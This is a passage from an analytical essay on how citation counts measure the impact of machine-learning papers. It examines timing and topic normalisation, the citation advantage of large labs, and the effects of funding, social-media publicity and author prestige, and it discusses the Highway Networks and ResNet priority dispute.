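Paper A has the most citations, D the most per month, and C the highest percentile. D's lead is fragile, because three fewer citations would bring it down to 2.5 a month, behind B. Citations per month is a fair measure only if citations arrive steadily, so it penalises papers that are waiting for their first conference deadline and older ones whose citations have tailed off. It also doesn't adjust for topic, so C comes last even though it is among the most-cited papers in a quiet area.

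The percentile corrects for the popularity of the topic and for general growth in citations. But it compares January papers directly with November papers from the same year, so A ranks above B after ten more months of collecting citations. It also depends on how broadly the topic is defined. C's percentile would probably be far lower if its group were all of machine learning. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) ranks NeurIPS papers within each year without separating topics, so it compares theory papers directly with papers on language models. The percentile also hides large differences at the top, where papers with 1,000 and 100,000 citations may both score above 99. Neither measure removes cumulative advantage or any advantage that comes from the authors' lab, and neither corrects for an incomplete database.

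A narrower window deals with the January and November problem. In 2008 Newman compared network-science papers with others that appeared at about the same time, and scored each by how many standard deviations its citation count was above the average. *Prediction of highly cited papers* (Newman, 2013) checked the results five years later. The fifty papers with the highest scores typically had 5.2 times as many citations as in 2008. In random groups with the same total number of citations in 2008, the typical paper had 2.2 times as many. Some of the difference may be due to age, since newer papers have more of their citations still to come. Newman also had to exclude papers with fewer than five citations, because a single citation soon after publication could produce a very high score.

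### How long to wait

A citation count from a paper's first six months is not very informative unless it is exceptionally high for the topic. After about a year, a count of five or more from a well-maintained database can help separate the most-used papers on a topic from the neglected ones. Finer rankings need two or three years. These thresholds are rough, and theoretical papers probably need longer because they tend to gather citations slowly.

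The ICLR data are weak evidence that waiting a year is enough. Counts after 12 and 17 months ranked papers almost identically, with a correlation of 0.992, but this is unsurprising because the later count includes all the earlier citations. Seventeen months is also still early in the life of a paper. A standard citation measure used in other sciences counts the year of publication and the next three calendar years. Even that is too short for many astronomy papers, according to *Bibliometric benchmarking across astronomy journals* (2025).

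Waiting for citations is a problem when methods go out of date quickly. If a training method is worth using for eighteen months before a better one replaces it, an engineer who waits a year for its citation count can use it for only six. Sorting by total citations favors even older work. In Li and colleagues' data, which run to 2024, the five most-cited machine-learning papers all date from 2020 or earlier. A historian or a funder reviewing a decade of work can wait for citations to accumulate, but a hiring committee often can't, because a new graduate's best paper may be less than a year old.

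## How much more the papers of large labs are cited

Papers from large labs collect more citations than university papers of the same age. When researchers compared typical papers, or adjusted for differences such as topic and team size, the labs' papers had about twice as many citations. The gap between averages can be much wider, because thousands of researchers use a few of the labs' models and software packages and cite the papers that describe them.

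### Funding and citations at ten conferences

Gnewuch and Ruas took 49,811 papers published at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 and sorted them by the funders that the authors had acknowledged, as recorded in Scopus. The h5-index in the table is the h-index of a group's papers from those five years. The last column divides this index by the number of papers in the group.

| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index | h5-index as a share of papers |
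|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 | 11.9% |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 | 3.5% |
| None recorded | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 | 1.9% |

The median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, nearly twice the 44 of the median paper with public or non-profit funding and more than eight times as many as the median paper with no recorded funding. Most of that eightfold gap is associated with having any funding at all, since papers with public or non-profit funding also had 4.4 times as many citations as those with none recorded. The twofold gap is therefore the better measure of what sets industry apart. A handful of famous papers cannot explain it, because a median does not depend on how many citations the top papers have.

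Industry funding is an imperfect marker of a large lab. Company employees who write a paper on salary have no grant to acknowledge, so some of the labs' own papers were probably counted as unfunded. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, looked at affiliation instead and found that 27.65% of 58,687 language-processing papers had a company-affiliated author. The share stayed above 25% from 2018 onward, whereas Gnewuch and Ruas found industry funding for only about 11% of language papers from 2018 to 2022.

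The medians also pool all five years and all topics. Language processing and computer vision, both popular areas, made up 58% of the industry-funded papers, so part of the gap may come from the choice of topic. NeurIPS is missing because the researchers' version of Scopus did not include it. The absolute counts also need some caution, because multiplying each group's mean by its number of papers and adding the results gives 6.7 million citations, almost three times the 2.3 million incoming citations the researchers say they analysed. The ratios between groups are probably more reliable.

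### The claim of 12%, 4% and 2%

Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. These percentages are rounded from the last column of the table. They are misleading because the number of citations a paper needs to count as highly cited differs by group (570, 893 or 380) and because the ratio is biased towards small groups.

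Suppose that in any group of papers, the share with at least c citations is 10/c, so 10% have at least 100 and 1% have at least 1,000. A group of 1,000 papers then has an h-index of 100, which is 10% of its size. A group of 100,000 has an h-index of 1,000, which is 1% of its size. Dividing the h-index by group size makes the smaller group seem to have ten times the share of highly cited papers, even though citations follow the same pattern in both groups.

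A fairer comparison uses the same citation threshold for every group. Of the industry-funded papers, 11.9% have at least 570 citations. The unfunded papers have an h-index of 380, which means that no more than 380 of them have over 380 citations, so at most 380, or 1.9%, can have 570. The gap between these two groups is therefore still at least sixfold.

The gap between industry-funded papers and those with other funding probably shrinks when both are held to the same threshold of 570 citations. At least 893 papers with other funding have 893 or more citations, and an unknown number have between 570 and 893. If doubling the threshold cuts the number of papers that meet it to between a half and a quarter, about 1,400 to 2,200 papers with other funding have at least 570 citations, or 5.6% to 8.7% of them. Industry-funded papers would then be 1.4 to 2.1 times as likely to reach 570 citations,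 not three times as the published percentages imply. This is a rough estimate, but it fits the twofold gap between the medians.

The paper makes a second statistical mistake when it concludes from a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations that funding type accounts for 13.3% of the variance. The share of variance is the square of the correlation, which is about 0.018, or 1.8%. The paper also attributes the correlation to Levene's test, which checks whether groups have the same spread and does not produce a correlation.

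A share of 1.8% is compatible with a large gap between medians because citation counts vary greatly within every group. The typical industry-funded paper gets twice as many citations, but knowing who funded a paper barely helps predict its citations.

### Do the labs mostly cite each other?

If the labs' papers mainly cited other labs' papers, the gap would be less impressive. Gnewuch and Ruas examined this with two measures. The first, which they call the Citation Preference Ratio, is

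CPR = (the group's share of all citations) / (the group's share of all papers).

A group's share of citations can be divided by its share of papers, so a group with 15% of the citations and 10% of the papers has a ratio of 1.5. In citations from AI conference papers, the ratio for industry-funded work rose after 2019 and passed 1 by 2021.

Oddly, unfunded work had a higher ratio than industry-funded work until 2022, although the typical unfunded conference paper had only 10 citations. Calculated from the means in the table, the ratio is about 2.3 for industry-funded papers and about 0.4 for unfunded ones. The mismatch may arise because conference papers also cite older work and work published elsewhere, for which Scopus may have poorer funding records. In that case, part of the rise in the ratio could come from differences in those records.

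The second measure is of insularity, the tendency of a group to cite its own kind. The share of references that industry-funded papers gave to other industry-funded papers was 2 percentage points above the average share that all three groups gave to industry-funded papers. That average includes industry's own share, so the gap between industry-funded papers and the other two groups was about 3 points. The paper's title says that industry-funded work has "greater insularity", but both other groups favoured their own kind more strongly by this measure.

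The tendency of industry-funded papers to cite each other is too small to explain more than a little of the citation gap. In 2022, 15% of the references in industry-funded papers were to other industry-funded work. If the figure for all other papers were 12%, and a tenth of the citing papers had industry funding, the overall share would be 12.3%, so this tendency would raise citations to industry-funded work by only 2.5%. Most of the growth in those citations came from papers without industry funding. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of references going to industry-funded work grew by 44% in papers with public or non-profit funding, slightly faster than in industry-funded papers.

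### Comparing authors by employer

Studies that classify papers by their authors' employers find a gap of similar size. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) examined conference papers from 1995 to 2020 and identified the 10% of each year's papers with the most citations after five years. For papers from 2015, all-industry teams were 74% more likely to reach the top 10% than all-academic teams. Industry's lead remained after the study adjusted for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige.

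Mixed teams did best in the raw figures, but their advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for team size and field. Collaborations tend to have more authors and to work on popular topics, so raw figures can overstate their advantage.

*Visibility Is Not Disruption*, a student project by Chow and Poon at the University of Hong Kong, found a similar pattern in a larger dataset of 399,881 AI articles and preprints from 2010 to 2021 in OpenAlex. After statistical adjustment, industry papers had a 19.3% probability of reaching the top tenth for citations, compared with 15.4% for mixed papers and 9.4% for academic ones. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) describes two earlier studies, by Jee and colleagues and by Färber and Tampakis, that also found greater citation impact for papers with company authors.

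Liang and colleagues found that academic teams scored higher than industry teams for novelty, measured by how unusual a paper's combination of references was. In 2020, the academic teams' median score was 2.8 times that of industry teams. An unusual reference list is only a rough sign of a new idea, but nothing in these results suggests that large labs get more citations because their papers are more original.

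The two studies disagree about another measure, the disruption index. It is high when later papers cite a paper but not the older work it built on, as if it had replaced that work. Liang and colleagues found that industry papers scored 42% higher than academic ones on average. Chow and Poon found that 10.3% of academic papers reached the top tenth, compared with 7.8% of industry papers. The studies used different samples and statistics, so it is unclear which sector's papers are more disruptive.

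### Generative AI and safety research

The gap between averages is wider in research on generative AI. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The study divides the credit for joint papers, so a company with two of a paper's four authors gets half a paper and half its citations. On this basis, the companies averaged 78 citations per paper and the universities 22.

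Average citations per paper also varied widely among the companies. OpenAI averaged 278, Meta 196, Anthropic 131, Google DeepMind 72 and Microsoft 32. Microsoft was barely ahead of the University of Washington, which averaged 30. Google DeepMind had by far the largest total, with 69,453 citations, more than the four leading universities combined.

Some of the gap comes from how the researchers gathered the papers. They took OpenAI's and Anthropic's papers largely from the companies' websites, which are likely to feature research the companies consider important. They found the universities' papers by searching OpenAlex for keywords, which turns up minor papers along with major ones. One keyword was "transformer", which also appears in papers about electrical equipment. They used Google Scholar to fill in missing citation counts, and its counts tend to be higher than those of OpenAlex. This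 widened the gap if the labs' papers lacked counts more often, as seems likely for Anthropic, which had no papers in OpenAlex.

The data understate OpenAI's citations because they omit those of its 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had been cited about 13,000 times. Including them would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by nearly three-quarters. When one paper can change the total that much, the average is a poor measure of how often the lab's typical paper is cited.

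Of the 9,439 papers, 1,178 dealt with safety and reliability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the six universities. Most of the labs' citations were for work on alignment (getting models to behave as people intend) and on testing models. Work on ethics and bias made up a larger share of the universities' citations than of the labs'.

Strauss and colleagues therefore compared the two groups again after accounting for the type of safety research. A university paper had at most about a 2% chance of being among the 1% most-cited papers, while a company paper had up to about a 9% chance. Topic is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, they did not account for a paper's age and treated missing values as zeros, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

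### The hundred most-cited papers of each year

Companies have recently produced fewer of the most-cited AI publications. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of AI, used OpenAlex to find the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year from 2021 to 2024. Industry accounted for 17 of them in 2021, 19 in 2022 and six in 2024, while academia had the most every year. Google and Stanford University each contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, and Microsoft and the Chinese Academy of Sciences to five each.

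The survey counts joint work with universities separately from the six industry papers. Google alone had seven papers on the list, so at least one of them must have been joint work. Industry produced about 11.5% of all AI publications in 2024, so six of the top 100 is no more than its share, though the two figures may treat joint papers differently.

The fall may have causes other than researchers paying less attention to companies. The 2024 papers have had little time to collect citations, so the list could change. OpenAlex also severely undercounts citations to some famous papers, including the one that introduced the transformer. The labs may also be publishing less of their best work. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public generative AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, especially at Google DeepMind.

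Stanford HAI reports that industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models released in 2025, and academia produced one. A lab that keeps its methods secret can greatly influence the field without publishing a paper that anyone can cite.

### A conference with no gap between typical papers

A company co-author does not always bring more citations. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* compares 40 papers that had a company co-author with 654 that did not, all at least three years old. The company papers averaged 30.0 citations and the others 7.5, but the median was 4 in both groups. A test comparing the papers' ranks by citations showed no significant difference.

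A single paper, which describes BERTimbau, accounts for the gap between the means. BERTimbau is a Brazilian Portuguese version of Google's language model BERT, and researchers from the company NeuralMind helped create it. The paper had 1,008 citations. The other 39 company papers averaged about 4.9, which is below the average for papers without a company author.

Forty papers are too few to rule out a modest advantage, and most of the companies were not large labs. The bank Itaú Unibanco had the most papers at the conference, followed by IBM Research and two Brazilian start-ups. The result still suggests that a company affiliation alone does little to increase a paper's citations, and that one widely used model can make a whole group look influential.

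### Citations earned by use

The explanation most favourable to the labs is that they make things other researchers need. Suppose a university team wants to build a system that answers medical questions. It cannot afford to train a language model from scratch, so it downloads one that a company has released, trains it further on medical text, and cites the company's report. It writes its code in PyTorch, a software library created by Meta, and cites the PyTorch paper. Its results table compares the system with models from three other companies, which adds three more citations. The team has now cited large labs five times for models and software, before citing anyone for an idea.

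Technical reports can gain thousands of citations without peer review. Alibaba's 2024 preprint on its Qwen2.5 models had more than 11,000 citations on Google Scholar in 2026. Researchers can download and adapt these models, so many have a reason to cite the report.

Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that tools like PyTorch help explain the growing preference for industry-funded work. But such tools cannot explain much of the difference between the medians of 86 and 44. The PyTorch paper appeared at NeurIPS, which is missing from the data, and most technical reports never appear at a conference. Even if the data included them, a few very highly cited papers would barely change a median.

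The twofold gap between typical papers must therefore have other causes. Topics, better-funded experiments, publicity, well-known names and smaller releases of code and data may all contribute. Studies of conference papers probably also understate the labs' lead in total citations, because they leave out technical reports.

### Experiments that only a lab can afford

Money also lets large labs produce results that nobody else can. The first three models in OpenAI's GPT series had 0.12 billion, 1.5 billion and 175 billion parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Only a group with an enormous computing budget can train a model of the largest size and find out how it behaves. Later papers on how such models behave have to cite that group, because it is the only source.

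Liang and colleagues examined 173 notable language and vision models and found that in 2022, industry teams produced 25 that set a new performance record, while academic teams produced two. Around 2012, at the start of the deep-learning era, academic teams produced most of the record-setting models. But the data include only models with at least 1,000 citations, so a record-setting university model with 300 would be left out. We therefore can't use the comparison to tell whether better models attract more citations.

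A larger budget can improve the research itself. A large lab can train a model ten times from different random starting points and report how much the results vary, while a university team may be able to afford only one run. The lab can also test each part of a method separately. Papers with such experiments are sounder and more useful, so readers have good reason to cite them. Part of the large labs' lead in citations would then reflect better papers, even if researchers at labs and universities were equally talented.

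### When use is evidence of quality

Use is good evidence of significance, especially when researchers had a choice and could try the product themselves. PyTorch competed with free alternatives, including Google's TensorFlow, and programmers could find out within days which library suited them. So if thousands of them chose PyTorch, their citations are some evidence of how well it works.

Citations are weaker evidence of quality when researchers have little choice about what to use. Suppose 500 papers report results on one dataset. A team that switches to a better dataset can no longer compare its method with those 500, so it may stay with the old one. The old dataset then keeps gaining citations because so many papers already use it. A model can also keep gaining citations after better ones appear, because researchers want their results to be comparable with earlier work.

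Using a product tests whether it works, but not every claim in the paper about it. For example, a technical report might credit a model's performance to a new training method when the real cause was better data. Thousands of teams could download the model, confirm that it performs well, and cite the report without learning that its explanation is wrong. Their citations would be evidence that the model works, but not that the report is sound.

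Outsiders often cannot check such an explanation. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code. For several of the models that took the most computing power, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, developers also withheld the parameter count, training data size and training time. An expert could not reproduce the results from a report that omits these details, so the report falls short on clarity even if it is highly cited.

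A citation total also doesn't show why papers cite a report. Suppose a lab's report has 5,000 citations, with 3,000 from papers that build on the model, 1,500 from papers that compare their own systems with it, and 500 from papers that discuss the training method. A university paper about a rival training method has 800 citations, all from papers that discuss the method. The report has more than six times as many citations, but more papers discuss the university's method than the lab's.

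How much this matters depends on what the count is used for. An engineer choosing a model to build on can treat heavy use as a recommendation, since many people have already tried the model. A funder looking for original ideas should give heavy use much less weight. A hiring committee that compares raw counts may reward candidates for the size of a previous employer's budget, since a candidate from a large lab may owe many citations to the lab's computers and engineers.

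## What publicity and well-known names add to a citation count

Researchers can only cite papers they have heard of. When a large lab posts a paper, its communications staff may write a blog post, journalists may cover it, and employees with large followings may share it, all on the same day. A paper from an unknown group may get no more than an arXiv listing and a post from its first author. Critics of citation counts argue that much of large labs' lead in citations reflects attention, and that an equally good paper from a less famous group would get fewer citations.

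A lab can gain citations by doing better work, by publicising it, or by being well known, if readers notice or trust a paper because of where it came from. Only the last two bias citation counts as a measure of quality. If a lab's money pays for better experiments, the extra citations reflect a better paper, even if that may be unfair to poorer groups.

Publicity, a well-known name and the quality of the work are hard to separate as causes of citations because each affects the others. A famous name attracts journalists, but also the funding and talented applicants that improve the work. People share good papers more, so a heavily publicised paper may have deserved the attention. Early citations tend to attract later ones, so a small boost from publicity in the first week could grow. To measure the bias, a researcher has to hold the work fixed and change only the publicity or the name.

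Publicity favours well-known institutions. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025) examined 20.9 million journal articles from all fields in *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication*. The 50 top-ranked universities produced 21.3% of the articles but received 42.7% of the mainstream media coverage, 30.5% of the coverage on Twitter (now X) and 31.3% of the citations. A university's rank still predicted coverage after the researchers adjusted for a paper's citations and novelty. They did not look at company labs separately.

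### Two accounts that share machine-learning papers

Many machine-learning researchers find new papers through a few accounts on X. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues studied two of these accounts, run by AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, in *AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process* (2024). Both have large audiences and regularly post about new preprints, mostly by other people. Between December 2018 and October 2023, AK shared 9,171 papers and Komatsuzaki shared 1,273. Half of the posts appeared within a day of the paper's release on arXiv.

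The researchers paired each shared paper with a similar one that the account had not shared. Both papers had to come from the same year and venue, and fall into the same bins for the number of authors and for the h-indexes and citation totals of the first author and the most prominent author. Among the papers that met these conditions, an algorithm picked those whose titles and abstracts were closest in topic. This produced matches for 6,890 of the papers AK had shared and 955 of those Komatsuzaki had shared.

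The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, about 1.7 times the median of 14 for their controls. The papers Komatsuzaki shared had a median of 31, about 2.6 times the median of 12 for their controls.

Weissburg and colleagues compared conference review scores to check whether the accounts had picked better papers. They found no significant difference between shared papers and controls, but they had scores for both papers in only 939 of 7,222 pairs. Review scores are also noisy, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference in quality.

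They then used the review scores to correct for hidden differences between the groups. The estimated effect of sharing is

(gap in the share of papers with high citations) − (gap in the share of papers with high review scores).

Suppose 60% of shared papers and 41% of controls are in the top half for citations, a gap of 19 percentage points. If 53% of shared papers and 50% of controls are in the top half for review scores, subtracting that 3-point gap from the citation gap gives a corrected effect of 16 points.

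In the real data, the uncorrected gap was 19 percentage points for reaching the top half for citations, 16 for the top quarter and 9 for the top tenth. The corrected effects were smaller, but all were still statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that sharing does less for very highly cited papers, but in relative terms it may do more. If the two groups are the same size and the top tenth is drawn from both combined, a 9-point gap means 14.5% of shared papers reach it, compared with 5.5% of controls.

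The correction works only if hidden differences between papers affect review scores as much as they affect citations, which is doubtful. A paper that solves a problem thousands of people have, or comes with unusually good code, may get far more citations without scoring much higher. Somebody who picks out promising papers every day would probably notice it.

The matching also didn't account for authors' employers. A Google paper could be matched with one by equally well-cited professors, so the gap between 24 and 14 may partly reflect Google's name, blog and computers. The five authors whose papers Komatsuzaki shared most often all worked at Google, Microsoft or Meta for at least part of the period. This suggests that lab papers get plenty of this publicity, although prolific authors would top such a list even if he chose papers at random.

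Early attention can also be the first sign that people find a paper useful. Guandalino, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *GitScholar*, linked about 558,000 AI preprints to activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They trained a model to pick the 1,000 papers out of 94,525 that would have the most citations a year after publication. Adding GitHub activity raised the share of correct picks by up to 12 percentage points over a model that already used the citations so far and the authors' records. The activity helped most in the first weeks. Someone who copies a paper's code in its first week probably plans to use it, so early interest would predict citations even if publicity had no effect.

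### Experiments that assign tweets at random

Tweets and citations are often correlated. Peoples, Midway and colleagues (2016), for example, found a correlation across 1,599 ecology articles in *Twitter Predicts Citation Rates of Ecological Research*. But tweeted papers may differ from other papers in hidden ways that also affect citations. Choosing at random which papers to publicise removes this problem. Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024) tested whether tweets cause citations in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* and found no detectable increase.

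The eleven researchers were life scientists with between about 4,000 and 48,000 followers each. Each took one journal. In each round, the coordinator drew five of the journal's newest articles at random, and the scientist tweeted about one, leaving the other four as controls. Ten rounds produced 110 tweeted articles and 440 controls. In the five journals with download data, tweeted articles had 3.9 times as many downloads as controls on the day of the tweet. Three years later they had 12% more citations on Google Scholar and 7% more on Web of Science, but neither difference was statistically significant.

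Branch and colleagues tweeted too few articles to rule out a modest effect on citations. They calculate that they would have needed at least 330 tweeted articles to detect a true gain of 12%, and 770 to detect one of 7%. A calculation from their published results gives a plausible range for the effect on Google Scholar citations, from a loss of about 10% to a gain of about 35%. A gain of 70%, like the gap in AK's medians, is very unlikely in these journals.

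Other randomised trials also found little effect. In *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*, the 89 articles that a journal tweeted about averaged 5.35 citations after two years, and the 88 controls averaged 7.09, a difference that could easily be chance. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* reports no significant difference in citations among 162 articles after about a year. A broader campaign may do more, and it looks more like a large lab's publicity than a single tweet does. Branch and colleagues describe a trial in which a headache journal promoted 24 articles with press releases, graphics, and posts on many websites. Those articles had 11% to 19% more citations than 24 controls, depending on the database.

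The randomised trials isolate cause and effect much better, but the study of AK and Komatsuzaki is closer to the question about machine learning. In Branch and colleagues' experiment, an average tweet led only 18 people to click through to the article. A gain of 12% would be about 1.4 citations, or one for every 13 clicks, so it would have been surprising if the tweets had done much more. AK and Komatsuzaki have far larger audiences, including many people who write machine-learning papers and can cite a new preprint within weeks. Their posts probably cause some extra citations, but the true effect is likely to be well below 70%, because that figure also includes the effects of hidden differences between papers and of lab publicity.

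Even if sharing greatly increased citations, it would explain little of the labs' lead unless their papers were shared much more often than others. If sharing raised a paper's citations by 70%, and the accounts shared 30% of large-lab papers and 10% of other papers, average citations would rise by 21% for the labs and 7% for everyone else. That would put the labs only 13% ahead, whereas typical lab papers have about twice as many citations as comparable university papers.

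### Hiding the names of well-known authors

The best evidence about names comes from outside machine learning. At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), volunteers, mostly engineers, develop technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a proposal, and staff announce each one by email. From 1999, the staff sometimes replaced authors' names in these emails with "et al." when they were busy, though the proposal itself still listed everyone on its front page.

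*What's in a (Missing) Name?* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2009) used this accident to study 3,719 unsolicited proposals from 2000 to 2003, counting authors who had chaired an IETF working group as high status. When the emails showed the authors' names, the IETF eventually published about 15.5% of proposals with a high-status author and 5.5% of the others, a gap of 10 percentage points. The gap was only 3.4 points when the emails hid the names. Seeing a chair's name in one email therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the advantage.

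The name seems to have worked by attracting attention, since IETF members discussed a chair's proposal on more mailing lists when the email named the chair. Hiding names made no difference to another 1,326 proposals from working groups, which had often commissioned them and would have read them anyway. The main result is less certain than it looks, because the emails hid a chair's name in only 127 cases. The result also concerns publication, and a name may affect citations differently.

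Simcoe and Waguespack had no comparison of citations with names hidden and with names visible. They found that other IETF documents cited the chairs' published proposals more often than other authors' proposals, while patents and academic journals showed no clear difference. IETF members may have cited important colleagues out of deference, or the chairs may have written about topics that mattered mainly to members.

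Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively conclude that readers sensibly used names as a sign of quality, because in most comparisons the chairs' published proposals were cited at least as often as other people's. A researcher with fifty new preprints to choose from may have good reason to open the one from a successful lab first. But this still biases the citation count, because an equally good paper from elsewhere gets fewer readers. It also makes the count less informative. Someone who already knows that a paper is from Google learns less from its 300 citations if many who cited it read it because it was from Google.

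### Papers written before their author won an honour

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American foundation, appoints leading life scientists as its investigators. The appointment brings prestige and a large research budget, and the budget could improve a scientist's later papers. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, therefore studied papers that the scientists had published before their appointment, because the appointment could change how readers saw those papers but not their content.

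They paired 3,636 of these papers with papers by scientists who had won early-career awards. The papers in each pair came from the same journal and year, had about the same number of authors, and had nearly the same citation history until the appointment.

The new investigators' papers gained only slightly on their controls after the appointment, and the gain was mostly in recent papers. Over the next ten years, papers from the year before the appointment received an average of 24 more citations than their controls, which averaged 68, a rise of about 35%. Papers published two years before the appointment showed no visible gain. MIT News reports that the published version of the study found an average rise of 12%. The working paper also gives a figure of 12%, but for papers written after the appointment, when the extra money could have helped.

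The honour raised citations most where readers had the most reason to be unsure of a paper's quality. The gain was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals, and it was also larger for papers on newer topics and for scientists who were less eminent before the appointment. Readers have very little to go on when a machine-learning preprint is new and has no reviews or citations, so a well-known name could matter more there than in the life sciences.

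For recent papers, the honour may not have caused the extra citations. The selection committee may have chosen scientists because it recognised that their latest papers were about to become important, and those papers would have gained citations anyway. Azoulay and colleagues checked that elite scientists like those on the committee did not account for the extra citations, but the committee may still have predicted which papers would become important. On the other hand, all the scientists were already distinguished. The difference between an unknown university and a famous lab is bigger than the step this study measured, so it may have a bigger effect on citations.

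### Preprints and prestigious departments

Readers may also rely more on names when a paper has not been through peer review. *How Does Author Affiliation Affect Preprint Citation Count?* (Nishioka, Färber and Saier, 2022) compared 36,628 biology preprints with their later journal versions. On a scale from 0 (all institutions are cited equally) to 1 (one institution gets every citation), inequality between institutions was 0.23 for the preprints and 0.12 for the journal versions.

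The design is appealing because each paper serves as its own control. But citations to the preprints levelled off after about ten months, while those to the journal versions kept rising. Small counts vary more by chance, so noise alone could make the preprints look more unequal. The scale also does not show whether the institutions that did well were prestigious.

In *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* (2018), Morgan, Economou and colleagues studied how ideas spread between 205 computer science departments in the United States and Canada by tracing when each first published on five research topics. In 88 of 241 cases, the topic arrived with a newly hired professor who already worked on it, and 81% of those moves were from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one. For deep learning, hiring explained no more cases than expected by chance.

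Morgan and colleagues then simulated ideas spreading through the network of hires. Ideas of equal quality spread further when they started at a prestigious department. The advantage was greatest for weak ideas, while strong ones tended to spread widely from most places. Morgan and colleagues describe this as evidence that research from prestigious places outperforms work of similar quality from elsewhere. However, they assumed equal quality in the simulation and did not measure the quality of real ideas. The simulation is still useful because it shows how prestigious departments could have an advantage even if nobody is impressed by their names. 18 departments had trained half of all the professors, so more people could spread those departments' ideas.

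### Highway Networks and ResNet

Arguments about whether fame decides who gets cited often centre on two papers from 2015. "Highway Networks" is a preprint from May by Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked at IDSIA, a small AI institute in Switzerland. In December, four researchers at Microsoft released "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition", which introduced a design called ResNet. The ResNet paper has more than 200,000 citations on Google Scholar, dozens of times as many as "Highway Networks".

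Both papers address the same problem. A neural network processes its input in layers, and networks with many layers used to be very hard to train. Both designs help by letting a layer's input bypass the layer and rejoin its output. If x is the input and H(x) is what the layer computes from it, the general formula for a highway layer is

output = T(x) × H(x) + C(x) × x.

T and C are gates, which the network learns to set between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). In their experiments, the IDSIA researchers set C = 1 − T, so opening one gate closes the other. A ResNet layer has no gates:

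output = H(x) + x.

Schmidhuber argues that ResNet is a highway network with its gates always open, since setting the gates T and C to 1 in the general highway network formula gives the ResNet formula. He traces the idea to the LSTM, a network with memory that he and Sepp Hochreiter published in 1997. The ResNet paper cites highway networks but describes them as concurrent work, although they had appeared seven months earlier. Schmidhuber also points to later experiments by his own group, in which highway networks did about as well as ResNets at recognising images.

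The case for ResNet is that removing the gates made the design simpler and better. The highway layers that the IDSIA researchers tested could not keep the whole input and also add the layer's full output, because their two gates always summed to 1. In the Microsoft researchers' comparison on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a ResNet with 110 layers and 1.7 million parameters had an error rate of 6.43%, while the best highway network, with 2.3 million parameters, had one of 7.54%. A combination of ResNets also won the 2015 ImageNet competition, the field's best-known test of image recognition. In a follow-up paper, the Microsoft team found that adding highway-style gates to a ResNet increased its errors, so each group's own experiments support its own design.

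Schmidhuber has a strong claim to priority for the general idea, but the citation gap is poor evidence of a prestige effect because the two papers differ in much more than their authors' names. Schmidhuber was also already one of the best-known researchers in the field, so if fame determined citations, "Highway Networks" should have been cited heavily too. Microsoft's name and the publicity from the competition may have helped ResNet. But even the papers that Komatsuzaki shared had only about 2.6 times as many citations as their controls, while ResNet has dozens of times as many as "Highway Networks".

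A more likely explanation is that the Microsoft team released trained models that worked well, other researchers built them into their own systems, and later authors used ResNet because so many others did. Those later authors were right to cite the model they used. Their citations are good evidence of which design was more useful in practice, but they don't show who had the idea first.

### What a decisive test would require

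A decisive test would change the publicity or the name at random while keeping the paper the same, and then count citations. This would be easy to do for publicity, since an account like AK's could list papers worth sharing and toss a coin to decide whether to share each one. If citation counts vary about as much as they usually do (a standard deviation of 1.2 on the natural-log scale), 700 shared and 700 unshared papers would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20% gain. AK shared more than 9,000 papers in under five years, so collecting the sample would take less than a year. Other accounts might share the papers that lost the toss, just as AK had already shared 65% of the papers Komatsuzaki shared, and this would make the effect look smaller than it is.

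The effect of a well-known name is harder to test, because nobody can honestly publish the same paper from two different labs. But a search engine for papers could hide authors and affiliations from a random half of its users until they opened a paper, much as the IETF emails did by accident. Researchers could then compare how often the two groups cited large labs. Both groups would choose from the same papers, so differences in quality could not explain a gap between them.

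Another possible test is to study a lab that suddenly became famous. OpenAI became widely known when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, and researchers could compare later citations to its older papers with citations to similar papers from elsewhere. But ChatGPT also made language models a far more popular topic, so the papers being compared would need to be on exactly the same subjects.

No published study appears to have run such a test on citations to machine-learning papers. One of the closest, *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026), matched papers from general machine-learning conferences with the most similar papers from conferences on language processing. The papers at the general conferences had about 75% more citations. The gap was at least as large between papers by the same author, so an author's name cannot explain it. A bigger audience might explain the gap,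 but it might also arise because authors send their best work to the general conferences.

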